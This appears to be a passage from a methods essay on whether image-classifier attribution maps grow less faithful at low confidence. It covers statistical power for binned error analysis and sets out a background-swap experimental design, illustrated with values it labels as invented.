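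Newer work gives better reasons for concern. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) used three datasets of numerical measurements, such as the dimensions of rice grains. They divided predictions into three equal groups by epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and took 50 from each. When they added a little noise to the inputs, the ranking of features by SHAP score changed far more in the most uncertain group than in the other two. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar link between SHAP and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous data.

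Scores can be unstable and still faithful, so Mikriukov and colleagues also removed the features with the highest scores and measured how far the prediction moved. They used log-odds, which for two classes is the logit margin, because probabilities flatten near 0 and 1. Predictions with low uncertainty moved much further, and the researchers conclude that the maps of those predictions are more faithful. But a classifier with fixed weights would give that result even if every map were perfect. In the additive classifier, removing the strongest feature moves the margin by 4 when the object is clear and by 1 when it is faint. Removing random features within each group, for comparison, would help to separate the quality of the map from the amount of evidence. Predictions with low uncertainty also did better in a second experiment, which tested whether the scores fell on real features or on added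 noise.

Their test on pictures is weaker evidence. They added increasing noise to 100 photographs of tomato leaves, and at each step the average uncertainty rose and the maps became less like the originals. The noise may have caused both changes, and the test doesn't compare certain and uncertain predictions on ordinary pictures. They do show a few uncertain predictions whose maps were diffuse even without noise, a fault that would enlarge the background share.

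Other studies found no consistent decline. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) tested text classifiers and found that greater uncertainty went with less plausible explanations on one dataset and more plausible ones on two others. However, an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the classifier. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) measured faithfulness in systems that answer questions about pictures. One test restores a picture's pixels in order of their scores and tracks how quickly the original answer returns. The paper's own method scored 0.603 on correct answers and 0.591 on wrong ones, while an older method scored 0.560 and 0.572. These systems are not ordinary classifiers, but the results suggest a wrong answer doesn't necessarily have a worse map.

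A map can also look right when it isn't. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found networks that told cats from dogs mainly by one animal's features. Maps for the other animal still put most of their score on its body, but changing the highlighted pixels did not confirm that they mattered. The paper recommends against relying on a single measure.

### How many errors a bin needs

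If the background share of individual errors has a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the average of 40 errors is:

±1.96 × 0.2 / √40 = ±0.06

The interval for the difference between two such bins is ±0.09. A study would need about 250 errors in each bin to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. If the 88 errors in Ali and colleagues' test fell evenly into ten bins, each bin would have fewer than nine errors and an interval of about ±0.13.

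The usual formula for the interval assumes that errors are independent, but pictures from one class often share a type of background. If the 40 errors come from eight classes, five from each, and errors within a class have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens from ±0.06 to ±0.09. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole classes when they calculate the interval.

Singling out the most striking bin increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. With ten bins of 40 errors each and no true differences between them, the highest average will typically exceed the lowest by about 0.10. A peak between 0.5 and 0.6 that was noticed only after seeing the results could easily be due to chance.

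*Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026) shows the value of choosing the main comparison before running the experiment. Its detectors had done poorly on small objects, so it made accuracy on small objects the main measure before testing higher resolution. That accuracy improved (p = 0.018), although overall accuracy did not. The gain for medium objects was about four times as large, but its p-value was 0.075 because results varied so much between training runs. A background study also needs several training runs, since its results could vary in the same way.

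### A design that separates the explanations

A better study would change the object and the background separately, and also use attribution maps. It would start from pictures with corrected labels, a single labelled object and a hand-drawn outline. The researchers would sort the objects into narrow ranges of visible area and compare them only within the same range.

For each object they would choose two classes, the true one and a likely rival, and keep them throughout. They would also choose two backgrounds by a fixed rule, b from pictures of the rival and b′ from pictures of the true class, with the original objects removed. Pasting the object onto both gives composites with similar edges. The researchers would then run the fallback test described at the start, blurring the object only inside its outline so that its size doesn't change. The effect of the swap at step s is:

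D(s) = m(o_s, b) − m(o_s, b′)

Here m is the rival class's logit minus the true class's logit, and o_s is the object after step s. As a control, the experimenters would blur an equal area of the background, in case the network responds to the blur itself.

The researchers would have to measure confidence on a third background, c, that is not used to compute D. If they measured it on the composite with b, anything that happened to raise m(o, b) would raise both the swap effect and the confidence in the rival, so the two would be correlated by construction. They should also use c to identify errors, so that the background's influence on the selection does not carry over to b and b′.

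They would also make attribution maps of the same composites, with the logit margin as the output. Integrated gradients with two baselines, occlusion and HiResCAM would be reasonable choices, because their known faults differ. They would run an edge detector on the composites for comparison. They would check small scores separately, since Valle and colleagues could often erase grass, stones and water from a map without lowering its rating. The swaps can also test the maps. If a map's background score tracks D well at high confidence but poorly at low confidence, its background shares are not comparable between the two confidence levels.

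In the main analysis, the researchers would treat confidence as continuous, so that no result depends on where a bin ends. They would use bins only for display and set the bin limits before seeing any results. They would also control for object size and class, and repeat the analysis for several training runs and kinds of network.

### Results that would support each claim

The share claim would gain support if the background share of errors fell as confidence rose. This decline would have to appear under most of the attribution measures and among objects of equal size, and it would have to be larger than the edge detector's.

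If the replacement claim is true, the size of D at the original object strength should be larger for predictions that had low confidence on background c. Because D is measured in logits, softmax alone can't produce that difference. To apply the claim to low-confidence errors, researchers would have to find the same difference among the errors alone.

The fallback claim depends on how D changes as the same object fades. The values below are invented to show three possible results.

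| Classifier | Clear object | Moderate blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the evidence with fixed weights | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Falls back on the background | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Uses the background less as the object fades | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Only a rise in D would support fallback. A constant D would count against it, even if the background share rose. If D fell, the network would be using the background less when the object was unclear, perhaps because it recognises a scene partly through the object in it. The researchers should report these results separately for each class, because a rise for ships and a fall for dogs could cancel out and make the average D look constant.
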